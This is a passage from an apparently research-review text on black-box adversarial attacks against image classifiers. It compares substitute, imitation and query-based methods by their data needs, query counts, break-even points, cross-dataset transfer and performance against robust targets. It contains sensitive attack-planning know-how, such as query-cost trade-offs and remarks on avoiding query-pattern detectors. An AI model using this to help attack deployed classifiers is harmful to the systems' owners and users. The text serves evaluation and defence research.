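| SimBA | 0 | 0 | 752 per picture | 0 | scores | 5.41 | 96.78% |
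| Boundary Attack | 0 | 0 | 2,830 per picture | 0 | hard label | 9.49 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 0 | 4,680 per picture | 0 | hard label | 6.59 | 100% |
| Gradient estimation, grouped pixels | 0 | 0 | 8,000 per picture | 0 | scores | 1.9 | 98.4% |

**CIFAR-10**

| Method | Real images | Human labels | Queries | Pre-trained models | Feedback | Distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
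| Substitute, Zhou and colleagues | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | none | 1.01 | 47.27% |
| Substitute, Bhagoji and colleagues | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | none | 1.08 | 99.0% |
| Papernot attack, rerun by Zhou and colleagues | 200 | 0 | not listed | 0 | hard label | 1.66 | 2.31% |
| Imitation | 9,500 | 0 | 17.1 million | 0 | hard label | 1.29 | 99.58% |
| Imitation, small set | 200 | 0 | not listed | 0 | hard label | 1.32 | 64.50% |
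| DaST | 0 | 0 | not listed | 0 | scores | 1.18 | 59.71% |
| DaST | 0 | 0 | not listed | 0 | hard label | 1.19 | 28.42% |
| Shi and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 150,000 | 1 | hard label | not listed | 70.79% |
| SimBA | 0 | 0 | 502 per picture | 0 | scores | 1.76 | 99.37% |
| Boundary Attack | 0 | 0 | 1,937 per picture | 0 | hard label | 3.26 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 0 | 2,207 per picture | 0 | hard label | 2.59 | 100% |
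| Gradient estimation, grouped pixels | 0 | 0 | 7,680 per picture | 0 | scores | 0.32 | 99.0% |

The attacks using the two CIFAR-10 substitutes in the top rows had the same resources and nearly the same distortion, but one succeeded 47% of the time and the other 99%. Both the substitutes and the target networks were different. A gap of 50 points between rows from different papers may therefore have nothing to do with how much data each attack needs.

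The zeros also depend on what is counted. The Papernot attacker starts with equal numbers of each digit, so someone must first recognise the digits, and a strict count would include those 150 human labels. The zero for Shi and colleagues leaves out the real pictures used to train Stable Diffusion.

### One-off and per-picture queries

Zhou and colleagues list 1,800 queries per training image for the imitation attack, close to the 1,937 they list for the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10. The imitation attacker has to train on all 9,500 images before altering any picture, so the first altered picture requires 9,500 × 1,800 = 17.1 million queries. Later pictures require no more queries. The average is therefore 1,800 queries per altered picture only if the attacker alters exactly 9,500 pictures.

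Any attack's total follows from two numbers:

total queries = training queries + pictures attacked × queries per picture

For the imitation attack the second term is zero, and for SimBA, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump the first term is zero. The totals are equal when the number of pictures is

n = training queries / queries per picture

| Imitation attack compared with | Queries per picture, CIFAR-10 | Break-even, CIFAR-10 | Queries per picture, MNIST | Break-even, MNIST |
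|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 501.65 | 34,100 pictures | 752.32 | 22,700 pictures |
| Boundary Attack | 1,937.02 | 8,800 pictures | 2,830.44 | 6,000 pictures |
| HopSkipJump | 2,206.55 | 7,750 pictures | 4,679.57 | 3,650 pictures |

An attacker who wants to alter 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would need far fewer queries with any of the three query-based attacks than with the imitation attack. The imitation attack uses fewer queries than SimBA only when the attacker alters more than 30,000 pictures, three times the number in the CIFAR-10 test set.

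With 200 training images, the imitation attack might break even much sooner. At the same 1,800 queries per image, training would take 360,000 queries, and the attack would break even with SimBA after about 720 CIFAR-10 pictures and with HopSkipJump after about 160. However, its success rate would be only 64.5%.

*DaST* includes a similar comparison for the Azure MNIST model. With hard labels, training the substitute took 20 million queries, while the Boundary Attack averaged 670.54 queries per picture at almost the same distortion. DaST therefore uses fewer queries in total only after about 29,800 pictures. With scores, training took 2 million queries. The paper compares this version with greedy local search, a query-based attack that changes the pixels with the most effect on the scores. That attack averaged 297.07 queries per picture, so DaST uses fewer queries after about 6,700 pictures.

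### Correcting for success and distortion

Greedy local search succeeded on only 40.51% of pictures in that test, compared with 96.83% for DaST. If the attacker only cares how many pictures fool the target, and not which ones, the break-even becomes

n = (training queries / queries per picture) × (success of the query-based attack / success of the trained attack)

This correction lowers DaST's break-even against greedy local search from 6,700 pictures to 2,800. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowers the imitation attack's break-even against HopSkipJump from 11,200 pictures to 4,250. HopSkipJump averaged 1,527.84 queries but succeeded only 32.53% of the time, compared with 85.62% for the imitation attack on new images.

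Distortion is harder to correct for. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 test, HopSkipJump's distortion was twice the imitation attack's, 2.59 against 1.29. HopSkipJump can reduce its distortion by sending more queries. On ImageNet, its median distortion roughly halved between 5,000 and 10,000 queries. If doubling the queries also halved the distortion on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump would need about 4,400 queries per picture to match the imitation attack, and the break-even would fall from 7,750 pictures to about 3,900. The Boundary Attack's distortion was even larger, so its break-even of 8,800 pictures is probably too high as well.

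SimBA needs scores, so its low query count doesn't help against a target that returns only labels. If scores are available, a better score-based attack could raise the break-even point considerably. Against one that used 100 queries per picture, for example, the imitation attack would have to alter 171,000 pictures before it saved any queries.

Query-based attacks can also stop early. SimBA can stop as soon as the label changes, and the Boundary Attack can stop once the altered picture is close enough to the original. An attacker who needs only a few successes can give up on difficult pictures and try others. An imitation attacker can't save effort this way, because they must train a copy of the target before attacking any picture. If the target's owner then replaces the model, the copy may become much less useful and the attacker may have to repeat the training.

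### How reliable are the per-picture counts?

The largest uncertainty in these calculations may be the number of queries a query-based attack needs per picture. *DaST* lists 297 for greedy local search. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives 17,000 for the same attack at 70% success on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate 75,000 from the attack's settings, 500 queries in each of about 150 rounds. Depending on which figure is used, DaST's score-based version, with its 2 million training queries, would start to use fewer queries in total than greedy local search after about 6,700, 118 or 27 pictures.

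Query counts for the Boundary Attack vary even more and depend on when the experimenter stops the attack. The baselines here range from 671 to 2,830 queries per image, but Bhagoji and colleagues write that the attack can take up to 1.2 million to converge. At 1.2 million queries per image, attacking 17 images would take more queries than DaST's 20 million.

These figures can all be correct because they come from different targets and stopping rules. But a break-even point is only meaningful if the query-based attack ran on the same target and stopped at the distortion that the trained attack achieved. The comparison between DaST and the Boundary Attack meets both conditions, so its break-even point of 29,800 pictures is the most trustworthy, although it applies to a very simple model.

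### Substitute and query-based attacks on the same targets

Bhagoji and colleagues tested both families on the same networks with the same L∞ budgets, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their query-based attack estimates the target's gradient from its scores. To find the slope for pixel value i, the attacker makes that value slightly higher in one query and slightly lower in another:

slope_i ≈ (g(x + δe_i) − g(x − δe_i)) / 2δ

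Here g measures how much higher the target scores the top wrong class than the right one, and e_i changes only pixel value i. The attacker then uses the estimated gradient in FGSM or BIM.

A full estimate takes two queries per pixel value, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture. BIM needs a new estimate at every step, so 40 steps on MNIST take 62,720 queries. The attacker can instead change eight randomly chosen pixel values together and assign them all the same slope, which cuts the total to about 8,000 queries per picture on either dataset.

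For the substitute attack, they used another network trained on the same dataset, with no queries to the target. The table gives the better of their two BIM results for each substitute, with average L2 distortion in brackets:

| Target and goal | Substitute, 0 queries | Gradient estimation, about 62,000 queries | Gradient estimation, about 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 89.8% (4.75) | 100% (2.1) | 98.4% (1.9) |
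| MNIST, targeted | 54.5% (4.6) | 99.7% (2.7) | 73.8% (2.5) |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 99.0% (1.08) | 100% (0.26) | 99.0% (0.32) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 80.3% (0.95) | 100% (0.35) | 97.0% (0.49) |

The query-based attack won or tied every comparison, with much less distortion. But it used 8,000 queries per picture, and the ranking reverses for an attacker limited to fewer. A single FGSM step with grouped pixels succeeded 61.5% of the time on MNIST with 196 queries and 66.8% on CIFAR-10 with 768, well below the substitute's 89.8% and 99.0%. On CIFAR-10, even a single step using a full gradient estimate, which takes 6,144 queries, succeeded only 86.0% of the time.

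The substitute's results depended heavily on the target. An earlier version of the study, *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017), included a third CIFAR-10 target, a simple convolutional network with 81.4% accuracy. The same substitute fooled the ResNet-32 target 99.0% of the time but this one only 33.7% of the time, while gradient estimation with BIM fooled both every time. An attacker who can't query the target can't find out in advance how well the substitute will work against it.

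On MNIST, targeted success rose from 54.5% with one substitute to 76.7% with two, according to the study's supplement. Adding a third substitute, which had no convolutional layers, lowered it to 74.6%.

The study also shows that images can replace queries within a query-based attack. The attacker finds the directions in which a set of representative images varies most, called principal components, and estimates slopes only along those directions instead of grouping pixels at random. On MNIST digits, one step with 100 components took 200 queries and succeeded 88.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for random groups at 196 queries. On CIFAR-10 photographs, 400 components gave 66.9% with 800 queries, and random groups gave 66.8% with 768. The images raised the success rate by about 27 percentage points on MNIST but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, perhaps because digits vary in fewer ways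 than photographs.

### Has anyone varied images and queries together?

Bhagoji and colleagues varied the queries but not the substitute's training set, so their results don't show how many images would match a given number of queries. No published experiment appears to vary both independently and measure attack success.

*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) comes close. It fixes the attacker's number of queries and varies the number of real MNIST images, which is the right way to isolate the value of images. But the paper is about stealing a model's function. It concludes that real images are important, partly because Papernot and colleagues' doubling method produces inputs that the target misclassifies.

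In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) varied the number of real starting images and whether the feedback was labels or scores. Labels were enough to train an accurate copy, but scores improved transferability. They also chose the substitute's training settings by cross-validation on the starting images, which worked better than fixed rules. A comparison of image counts could therefore favour the attack with better training settings.

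More recent work varies only the number of queries. *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) tests an attack called GSBA with up to 1 million queries against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. With 500,000 queries, GSBA beat another generator-based attack that used 1 million, and with 250,000 it roughly matched the best ordinary substitute.

Shi and colleagues gave several attacks 150,000 queries each on CIFAR-10, with hard labels. Untargeted BIM succeeded 70.79% of the time with their method, 55.43% with an attack called TEBA and 11.94% with DaST. The DaST paper reports 28.42% with no fixed limit on queries, so an equal budget can favour attacks designed for small budgets. Shi and colleagues report a success rate of 98.68% in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with the 70.79% in this test.

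The substitute was already 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before any queries, and 200,000 queries raised this to 87.86%. Most of its accuracy came from training on images generated by Stable Diffusion, so the low query count is weak evidence of how far queries can replace images in general.

A direct test would train substitutes on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 real images, using 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million queries with each image set. These nine combinations would be enough to draw a rough curve of the image and query counts that give equal success, provided the target, perturbation budget and white-box method stay fixed. The slope of that curve would show how many fewer queries an attack needs when it has one more image.

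### How the ranking changes with the scarce resource

For a given target, the best attack depends on what the attacker lacks. The next table gives total queries for the untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks, using the published averages:

| Attack | 10 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures | 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute with the full training set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shi and colleagues | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
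| SimBA | 5,020 | 502,000 | 5.02 million | 50.2 million |
| Boundary Attack | 19,400 | 1.94 million | 19.4 million | 194 million |
| HopSkipJump | 22,100 | 2.21 million | 22.1 million | 221 million |
| Imitation, 9,500 images | 17.1 million | 17.1 million | 17.1 million | 17.1 million |

For ten pictures, a query-based attack is the obvious choice if the attacker can send queries at all, because training a copy isn't worthwhile for so few. Bhagoji and colleagues got 20 of 21 pictures past a commercial filter for explicit images, using an average of 228 queries per success. At 10,000 pictures, the imitation attack needs fewer queries than either hard-label attack but over three times as many as SimBA. At 100,000, it needs fewer than any of the three.

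An attacker who can't query the target can only use substitutes trained without the target's outputs. This may be common. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed AI systems in use, and the three most frequent combinations of input size and query allowance, which made up about 26% of the answers, all had a limit of fewer than ten queries. The survey wasn't restricted to image classifiers, but such a limit would rule out every attack in the table that sends queries.

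Real images are the main constraint when the subject is private, such as medical records or employees' faces. Query-based attacks and DaST then rank first because they need none, followed by the imitation attack, which needs 200. Which of these is best depends on the query limit and the number of pictures. A shortage of human labels rules out fewer methods, because every method in the tables except the substitutes trained on full training sets gets its labels from the target or needs none.

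The families can be compared by monetary cost, as *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* suggests, because a service's prices set a lower limit on what an attack costs. *DisGUIDE* estimates that 20 million queries cost up to $100,000, or up to half a cent each. At half a cent per query, training the imitation attack costs $85,500. It uses 40,500 fewer images and 50,000 fewer human labels than the full-data substitute on CIFAR-10, so each image saved costs $2.11 in queries. Ordinary labelled photographs are probably cheaper, but some medical scans are not for sale. The imitation attack's higher success rate may also justify the expense.

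The same review recommends dividing queries by the size of the target's training set, which makes results on different datasets easier to compare. The imitation attack sent 342 queries per CIFAR-10 training image, and the attack of Shi and colleagues sent 3. The attack in *Attackers Can Do Better* sent 0.9, and its copy was 6 to 9.5 points behind the copies from two earlier data-free attacks that sent 160.

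The order can change again if the attacker must avoid detection. PRADA is also the name of a defence that raises an alarm when the distances between a client's successive queries no longer resemble those of ordinary use. Juuti and colleagues report that it caught every copying attack known in 2018 without false alarms. *DaST* argues that its queries are harder to track because each input is different, whereas query-based attacks send many versions of one picture. That sounds plausible, but the paper doesn't test the claim against a detector.

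The comparison also depends on how much an attack is allowed to change the image. *BlackboxBench* (2023) reports that score-based attacks guided by a substitute keep high success rates even with very small perturbation budgets, while several pure transfer methods need larger ones. An attack that needs little data at a large budget may fail at a small one, however much data it has.

### Checklist for a claim that one attack needs less data

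- **Resource:** Find out whether "data" means real images, human labels, queries or pre-trained models, then look up the other three for both attacks.
- **Query count:** Check whether the figure is for one picture, one training image or the whole attack, and multiply it out.
- **Number of pictures:** Calculate the break-even point and compare it with the number of pictures a real attacker would want to alter.
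- **Feedback:** Check whether one attack sees scores while the other sees only labels.
- **Success:** Make sure both rates refer to the same target, goal and perturbation budget, and that failures count.
- **Baseline:** Look for a second source for the rival attack's figures, especially if the paper reran it with its own settings.
- **Equal resources:** Ask whether the rival could have used the same extra models or images, since the Square Attack overtook a newer method once Suya and colleagues gave it the same substitutes.
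- **Amounts tested:** Look for results at several data sizes with the number of queries fixed, because a single size can't show how little data would have been enough.

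## Whether a result on one dataset holds on another

With 200 training images, 20 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the imitation attack of Zhou and colleagues fooled its target 64.5% of the time. An attacker could scale the 200 images to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, in at least three ways, but none gives a safe estimate of how many images the attack would need. Keeping the total the same gives 200 images, keeping the number per class gives 20,000, and keeping the share of the standard training set (0.4%) gives about 5,100.

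With 200 images in total, at least 800 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would have no image. The target's answers might still reveal something about those classes, because the target can classify a perturbed image as any of them, but 200 images are unlikely to lie near most of the boundaries between classes.

The figure of 20,000 images assumes that a network learns each class separately and that all classes are equally hard to learn. Networks reuse what they learn about edges, textures and shapes, so the thousandth class should need fewer new images than the first. But many ImageNet classes are dog breeds that look alike, and 20 images per class may not be enough to tell one terrier from another. The number of queries is also a problem, since 20,000 images at 1,800 queries each would take 36 million queries.

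The number of training images per class varies among published attacks. The traffic-sign attack of Papernot and colleagues started with about 12 images per class and did as well as with 23. The no-box attack of Li and colleagues used ten per class on ImageNet, but it allowed large changes to the images and trained a new substitute for every image.

The number of classes also affects how good the substitute has to be. Untargeted attacks get easier with more classes, because a wrong class is more likely to be close to any given picture. Targeted attacks get harder, because most of the 999 wrong classes in a 1,000-class dataset are far away.

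### Substitutes that know only a few classes

Jalwana and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers using substitutes trained on web pictures to recognize at most 25 classes. This gave the attacker less help than usual. Of the 18 published attacks they list, 16 used substitutes trained on the target's dataset, and all 18 used the target's class labels.

Their procedure, which they call a pure black-box setting, works like this:

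1. **Collect pictures.** They chose 25 categories from their web collection, which came from services such as Flickr and Google, and removed the pictures that didn't match their label, about a quarter of the total.
2. **Train substitutes.** They trained networks of six designs on 2, 14 or 25 of the categories, with about 1,000 pictures per category.
3. **Train a generator.** The generator turns random noise into a pattern that fools the substitutes when added to a picture. The pattern isn't tailored to any one picture, which is why the attack is called universal.
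4. **Test on the target.** They added the patterns to pictures and measured how far the accuracy of three pre-trained ImageNet networks fell.

For comparison, they repeated the attack with substitutes pre-trained on ImageNet. The table shows the average fall in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points. Every row also includes a MobileNet-V3 and a DenseNet-121.

| Other substitutes | 2 classes, web pictures | 14 classes, web pictures | 24 classes, web pictures | 1,000 classes, ImageNet |
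|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| VGG-11 and VGG-16 | not tested | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | not tested | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

(The paper gives the largest set as 24 classes in some places and 25 in others.)

Removing the shared data and most of the shared labels reduced the attack's effect by 4, 10 and 14 points, so the web-trained substitutes kept 81% to 93% of it. The loss is real but small, given that the attacker used about 24,000 pictures instead of 1.28 million.

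Jalwana and colleagues trained and tested the generators on only six categories, including tanks, gorillas and koalas, so this encouraging result for attackers may not hold for the whole of ImageNet. All six are ImageNet classes, as are nine of the other 19 categories, so the attacker still had some of the target's labels. The web pictures probably also resemble ImageNet's, which came from web searches too. A universal pattern may also depend less on the exact position of a decision boundary than an attack made for one picture does, so a poor substitute may weaken it less.

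Jalwana and colleagues conclude that more classes generally make a better substitute. Their three-network results fit this, but with four networks, going from 14 classes to 24 increased the fall in accuracy by 2 points in one case and reduced it by 3 in the other. The number of networks mattered more. At 14 classes, adding a ResNet-34 raised the fall from 40 points to 61 with no new images. Against two-class substitutes, a smaller generator fed with varying noise also did about twice as well as a larger one fed with fixed noise (20.51 points against 10.66).

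They also reversed the experiment and used ImageNet networks to attack classifiers trained on the web pictures. The targets' accuracy fell by an average of 31 points with two classes, 38 with 14 and 50 with 25. They take this as evidence that two-class models are inherently more robust. Part of the difference may come from measuring the drop in accuracy, because an attack that reduces the target to guessing leaves 50% accuracy with two classes but only 4% with 25. The individual results are also erratic, and one set of substitutes did much worse against the 24-class target than against the 14-class one.

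In a last test, the attacker could query the target and trained the substitute on pictures near the target's class boundaries. The attacker found these by pushing a picture towards another class and halving the size of the push until two similar versions got different labels. With 10,000 such pictures per class, the attack gained 5.1 points over the version without queries, while 100,000 simple blends of two photographs gained about 3.5. The paper counts this as a tenth as many queries, but each search can take about six queries, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

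### Changing the overlap but not the amount

The comparison between web pictures and ImageNet changes both the number of pictures and the overlap. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) kept the number fixed. They trained the substitute and the target on half of a dataset each, and varied how many pictures the halves had in common, from none to all, and how many classes the two models shared. The attacker could not query the target, used a network of the same design, and ran up to 1,000 steps of PGD.

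The table gives the correlation between each kind of overlap and the attack's success. A value near 1 means that success rises steadily with overlap, and a negative value means that success tends to fall as overlap increases.

| Dataset | Classes | Shared pictures | Shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
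| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Having the target's own training pictures clearly helped on the two datasets with 100 classes, but not on the two with ten. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this, but the number of pictures per class may be the reason. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so training on either half may produce nearly the same network. CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, so it may matter more which ones the attacker has.

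If that is right, experiments like Mahmood and colleagues', which give the attacker leaked training images, show fairly accurately how well attacks would work with new images on CIFAR-10, but overestimate it on datasets with few images per class.

The effect of shared classes is harder to interpret because it changes sign between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On both 100-class datasets, results varied more from run to run when the models shared fewer classes. Experiments where the models share few classes should therefore include more runs than usual.

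Richards and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by modifying PGD. At each step, they ignore a random selection of the substitute's classes, repeat this with 100 different selections, and average the results, so that the attack can't depend on any one class. The number of shared classes then had almost no effect on the success rate, which rose smoothly with the proportion of shared pictures. An attacker could therefore test the worst case, with few shared classes and no shared pictures, and use the result as a lower bound on the success rate.

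All of these tests used an L∞ budget of 0.3, or about 77 on the 0-to-255 scale. That is an extreme change for a colour photograph, and the correlations might differ at 8/255 or 16/255.

### Image size and variety within a class

CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet have the same number of classes, but Mini-ImageNet's pictures are larger (84 by 84 pixels against 32 by 32) and more varied. Shared pictures had almost the same correlation with success on both datasets, so neither size nor variety seems to have changed how consistently shared pictures helped. But the substitutes had different designs on the two datasets, and a correlation doesn't show how many points the shared pictures added to the success rate.

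In theory, larger images should increase the number of training images a substitute attack needs. Jalwana and colleagues point out that a typical input has about 150,000 numbers, which makes it hard to collect enough images to represent the whole range of possible inputs. Two networks trained on different samples may then learn different things. But larger images also help the attacker, because the same L∞ budget allows a larger L2 distance. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the L2 distance can be seven times as large, and a less accurate substitute may be good enough.

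For query-based attacks, how much image size affects the number of queries depends on the method. Estimating the gradient with two queries per pixel value takes 301,056 queries on a 224 by 224 image, 49 times as many as on CIFAR-10. The Square Attack, which changes whole patches, often needs only a few queries even on ImageNet.

To measure the effect of image size alone, an experimenter could keep the same ImageNet pictures and classes, shrink the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, train targets and substitutes at both sizes, and compare the curves.

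Variety within a class should also raise the requirement, because a few pictures can't show every pose, background and colour. The clearest sign of this is in the experiment of Mahmood and colleagues, where 50% success took more than 30 times as many images on CIFAR-10 as on Fashion-MNIST. DaST also did much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. All three datasets have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain either gap, but differences in the targets and image sizes might. Variety in the attacker's own pictures may help, since *Attackers Can Do Better* found that a set more complex than the target's produced better copies than a simpler one.

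### Training in one domain and attacking another

Some attackers have no images that resemble the target model's training data. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and used them to alter ImageNet photographs. They report success rates of up to 99% with an L∞ budget of 10/255.

The generators with the highest rates were trained to fool substitutes that had learned from ImageNet. Although the attacker collected no ImageNet pictures, the attack depended on more than a million of them, so the result doesn't show that paintings alone are enough to fool an ImageNet classifier.

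In a stricter test, the substitute was ChexNet, a classifier of chest X-rays. These are the shares of ImageNet pictures on which each target changed its answer, with the same budget:

| Generator's training pictures | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
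| Comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

When both the substitute and the generator were trained on X-rays, the attack was only about 4 points better than random noise on two of the three targets. Training the generator on comics instead raised success by 8 to 12 points, perhaps because comics contain more varied shapes and colours. But the rates stayed far below 99%, which suggests that the substitute's training pictures matter much more than the generator's.

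Attackers are more likely to have ImageNet and want to attack a classifier trained on something else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, trained a generator on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures and tested it on seven other datasets, including house numbers, bird species, car models and aircraft types. They trained the generator to alter each picture so that the features in one of the substitute's middle layers differ as much as possible from those of the clean picture, since networks for different tasks may share such features. Training it to change the substitute's final answer would have tied it to ImageNet's classes. They also varied the brightness and contrast of the pictures during training, because datasets differ widely in both.

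*NAT* (2025) compares several of these attacks on the birds, cars and aircraft. They all used generators trained without any pictures from those datasets, and the table shows the average accuracy of nine targets:

| Attack | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.8% |
| Naseer and colleagues | 70.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50.9% |
| LTP | 50.0% |
| *NAT* | 40.9% |

The method of Naseer and colleagues lowered accuracy by only 20 points here. When Wang and colleagues retested it on ImageNet, it fooled ResNet-50 97.1% of the time and VGG-16 99.2%, although with a budget of 16/255. A success rate measured on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to how well the same attack works on another dataset. Newer methods have closed much of the gap without using any of the target's pictures. NAT, which attacks individual neurons in the substitute, lowered accuracy by 50 points, and with ten attempts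 per picture it left the targets only 18% accurate.

The best substitute also changes with the dataset. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports that a VGG-19 substitute gave the best results on the CIFAR datasets, where the targets had a similar design. On image datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, a pair of transformers trained without labels did better in most cases. An attacker who can't query the target can't be sure which substitute to choose.

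Even tests on "unseen" classes can involve classes that the attacker's models have already seen. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests targeted attacks on 800 ImageNet classes left out of the generator's training. It points out that a rival method, GAKer, processes each supposedly unknown class with a classifier pre-trained on all of ImageNet, so GAKer's attacker still benefits from images of the withheld classes.

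### Robust targets

Two targets trained on the same pictures can differ more than two datasets do. *RobustBlack* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using an L∞ budget of 4/255. It also tests stronger defences, including a Swin-L transformer that combines adversarial training with heavy data augmentation. These are untargeted success rates:

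| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| Square Attack | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |

LGV is a pure transfer attack that makes several versions of one substitute by training it further. TREMBA and BASES combine substitutes with queries. (The Square Attack's 79% is uncertain, because the paper also gives about that figure for a test with a larger budget and more queries.)

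LGV, TREMBA and BASES all used substitutes trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million images from the target's own distribution, yet they failed more than 96% of the time against the simplest defence. More images of the same kind are unlikely to change that. The Square Attack, which needs no training images, went from last place to first.

A data requirement measured on an undefended target can't be multiplied by a safety factor to cover defended targets, because a defence may lower the highest success rate the attack can reach with any amount of data. Suppose an attack needs 5,000 images to reach 80% success on an ordinary network. Against a robust one, it might never reach 80%, however many images it uses.

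More iterations or queries didn't help much either. In tests that apparently used a larger budget, five times as many iterations raised MIM's success rate against the adversarially trained network from 10.5% to 12.7%. Doubling the queries raised TREMBA's success rate from 32.7% to 37.8% and barely changed BASES's.

Switching from ordinary to robust substitutes helped more, raising success against robust targets by an average of about 6 points. The same switch lowered success against an ordinary target by 35 points, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended may have to prepare both kinds.

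In all of these tests, the substitutes and targets had the same classes and training data. Richards and colleagues tested adversarial training when the overlap was only partial. When the two models shared few classes, adversarially trained targets were up to 5.9 points less accurate under attack than ordinarily trained ones. They used a quick form of adversarial training and a very large budget, so this result doesn't contradict *RobustBlack*, but it suggests that a defence tested only against substitutes with the same classes as the target may work less well against other substitutes.

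Ordinary training settings can have a similar effect. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained undefended CIFAR-10 targets in different ways. They attacked each target with a transfer attack using ten substitutes and with the Square Attack using 500 queries per picture, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Target | Accuracy on clean images | Transfer attack | Square Attack |
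|---|---|---|---|
| One network, learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 100% | 74% |
| One network, learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 52% | 87% |
| Seven networks, each trained on a different part of the data, learning rate 0.1 | 86% | 37% | 59% |

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step. Lowering it for the target model halved the success of the transfer attack but helped the query-based one. Zimmer and Karame explain that a low rate gives a less smooth model, whose gradients match the substitute's less well but whose decision boundaries lie closer to the images. So even on one dataset, with no deliberate defence, the choice of target can change which of two attacks works better. A data curve for CIFAR-10 applies to the one classifier it was measured on, and an experimenter should repeat it on several.

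### Substitutes trained on web images

Many newer vision models learn from pictures collected from the web instead of from a fixed dataset. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match 400 million web pictures with their captions. Such a model is an attractive substitute for an attacker who knows little about the target, because its training data probably includes something similar to almost any picture.

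OpenAI hasn't published the images used to train its model, so outsiders can't check whether they include the target's training images, or even its test images. This makes it hard to measure how much data an attack needs. Suya and colleagues judge a pre-trained model by how closely its private training data match the target's, even if the attacker holds no images. That principle is right, but it can't be applied when the private data are unknown. Researchers who use such a model as a substitute can claim that the attacker collected no new images, but not that the attack works without in-domain data.

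*RobustBlack* names CLIP and similar models as a gap in its own tests. The 2025 cross-domain study offers partial evidence about such models, because its two transformers, DINO and MAE, learned general features without class labels. When Wang and colleagues retested that study's attack in 2026, it fooled a vision transformer slightly more often than LTP did (56.3% against 53.5%), but it did worse than LTP on VGG-16 (90.3% against 99.8%). Features learned without labels can therefore transfer well, though not always better than others. However, the usual versions of DINO and MAE were trained on ImageNet's pictures, so these results don't show what training on web data adds.

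An experimenter could estimate how much hidden overlap between the substitute's and target's training data helps an attack by training two targets on the same classes, one with old public photographs and the other with photographs taken after the substitute's release. If the attack works much better on the first target, overlap is a likely reason. The experimenter could also start with a web-trained model whose list of training pictures is published, remove pictures that closely match the target's data, and train a new substitute on the rest.

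### Combinations that lack a data curve

The amounts of real images tested so far cover only a few combinations of attack and dataset:

| Attack | MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, in-domain images | 600 to 60,000 | 500 to 50,000 | 2 to 20 per altered picture |
| Substitute, proxy images | none found | 1,000 to 5,000 | about 14,000 and 24,000, with the number of classes changing too |
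| Imitation | 200 and 9,500 | 200 and 9,500 | none found |

The largest gap in the evidence is on ImageNet, where substitute attacks have results for at most 20 in-domain images and for the full 1.28 million, but apparently for no number in between. The imitation attack seems to have no results on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 or any dataset of similar-looking classes, such as bird species. Query-based attacks that use extra images have been tested once with 100 to 1,000 of them. SemiAdv, which relies on 25,000 or more, has no tests with fewer.

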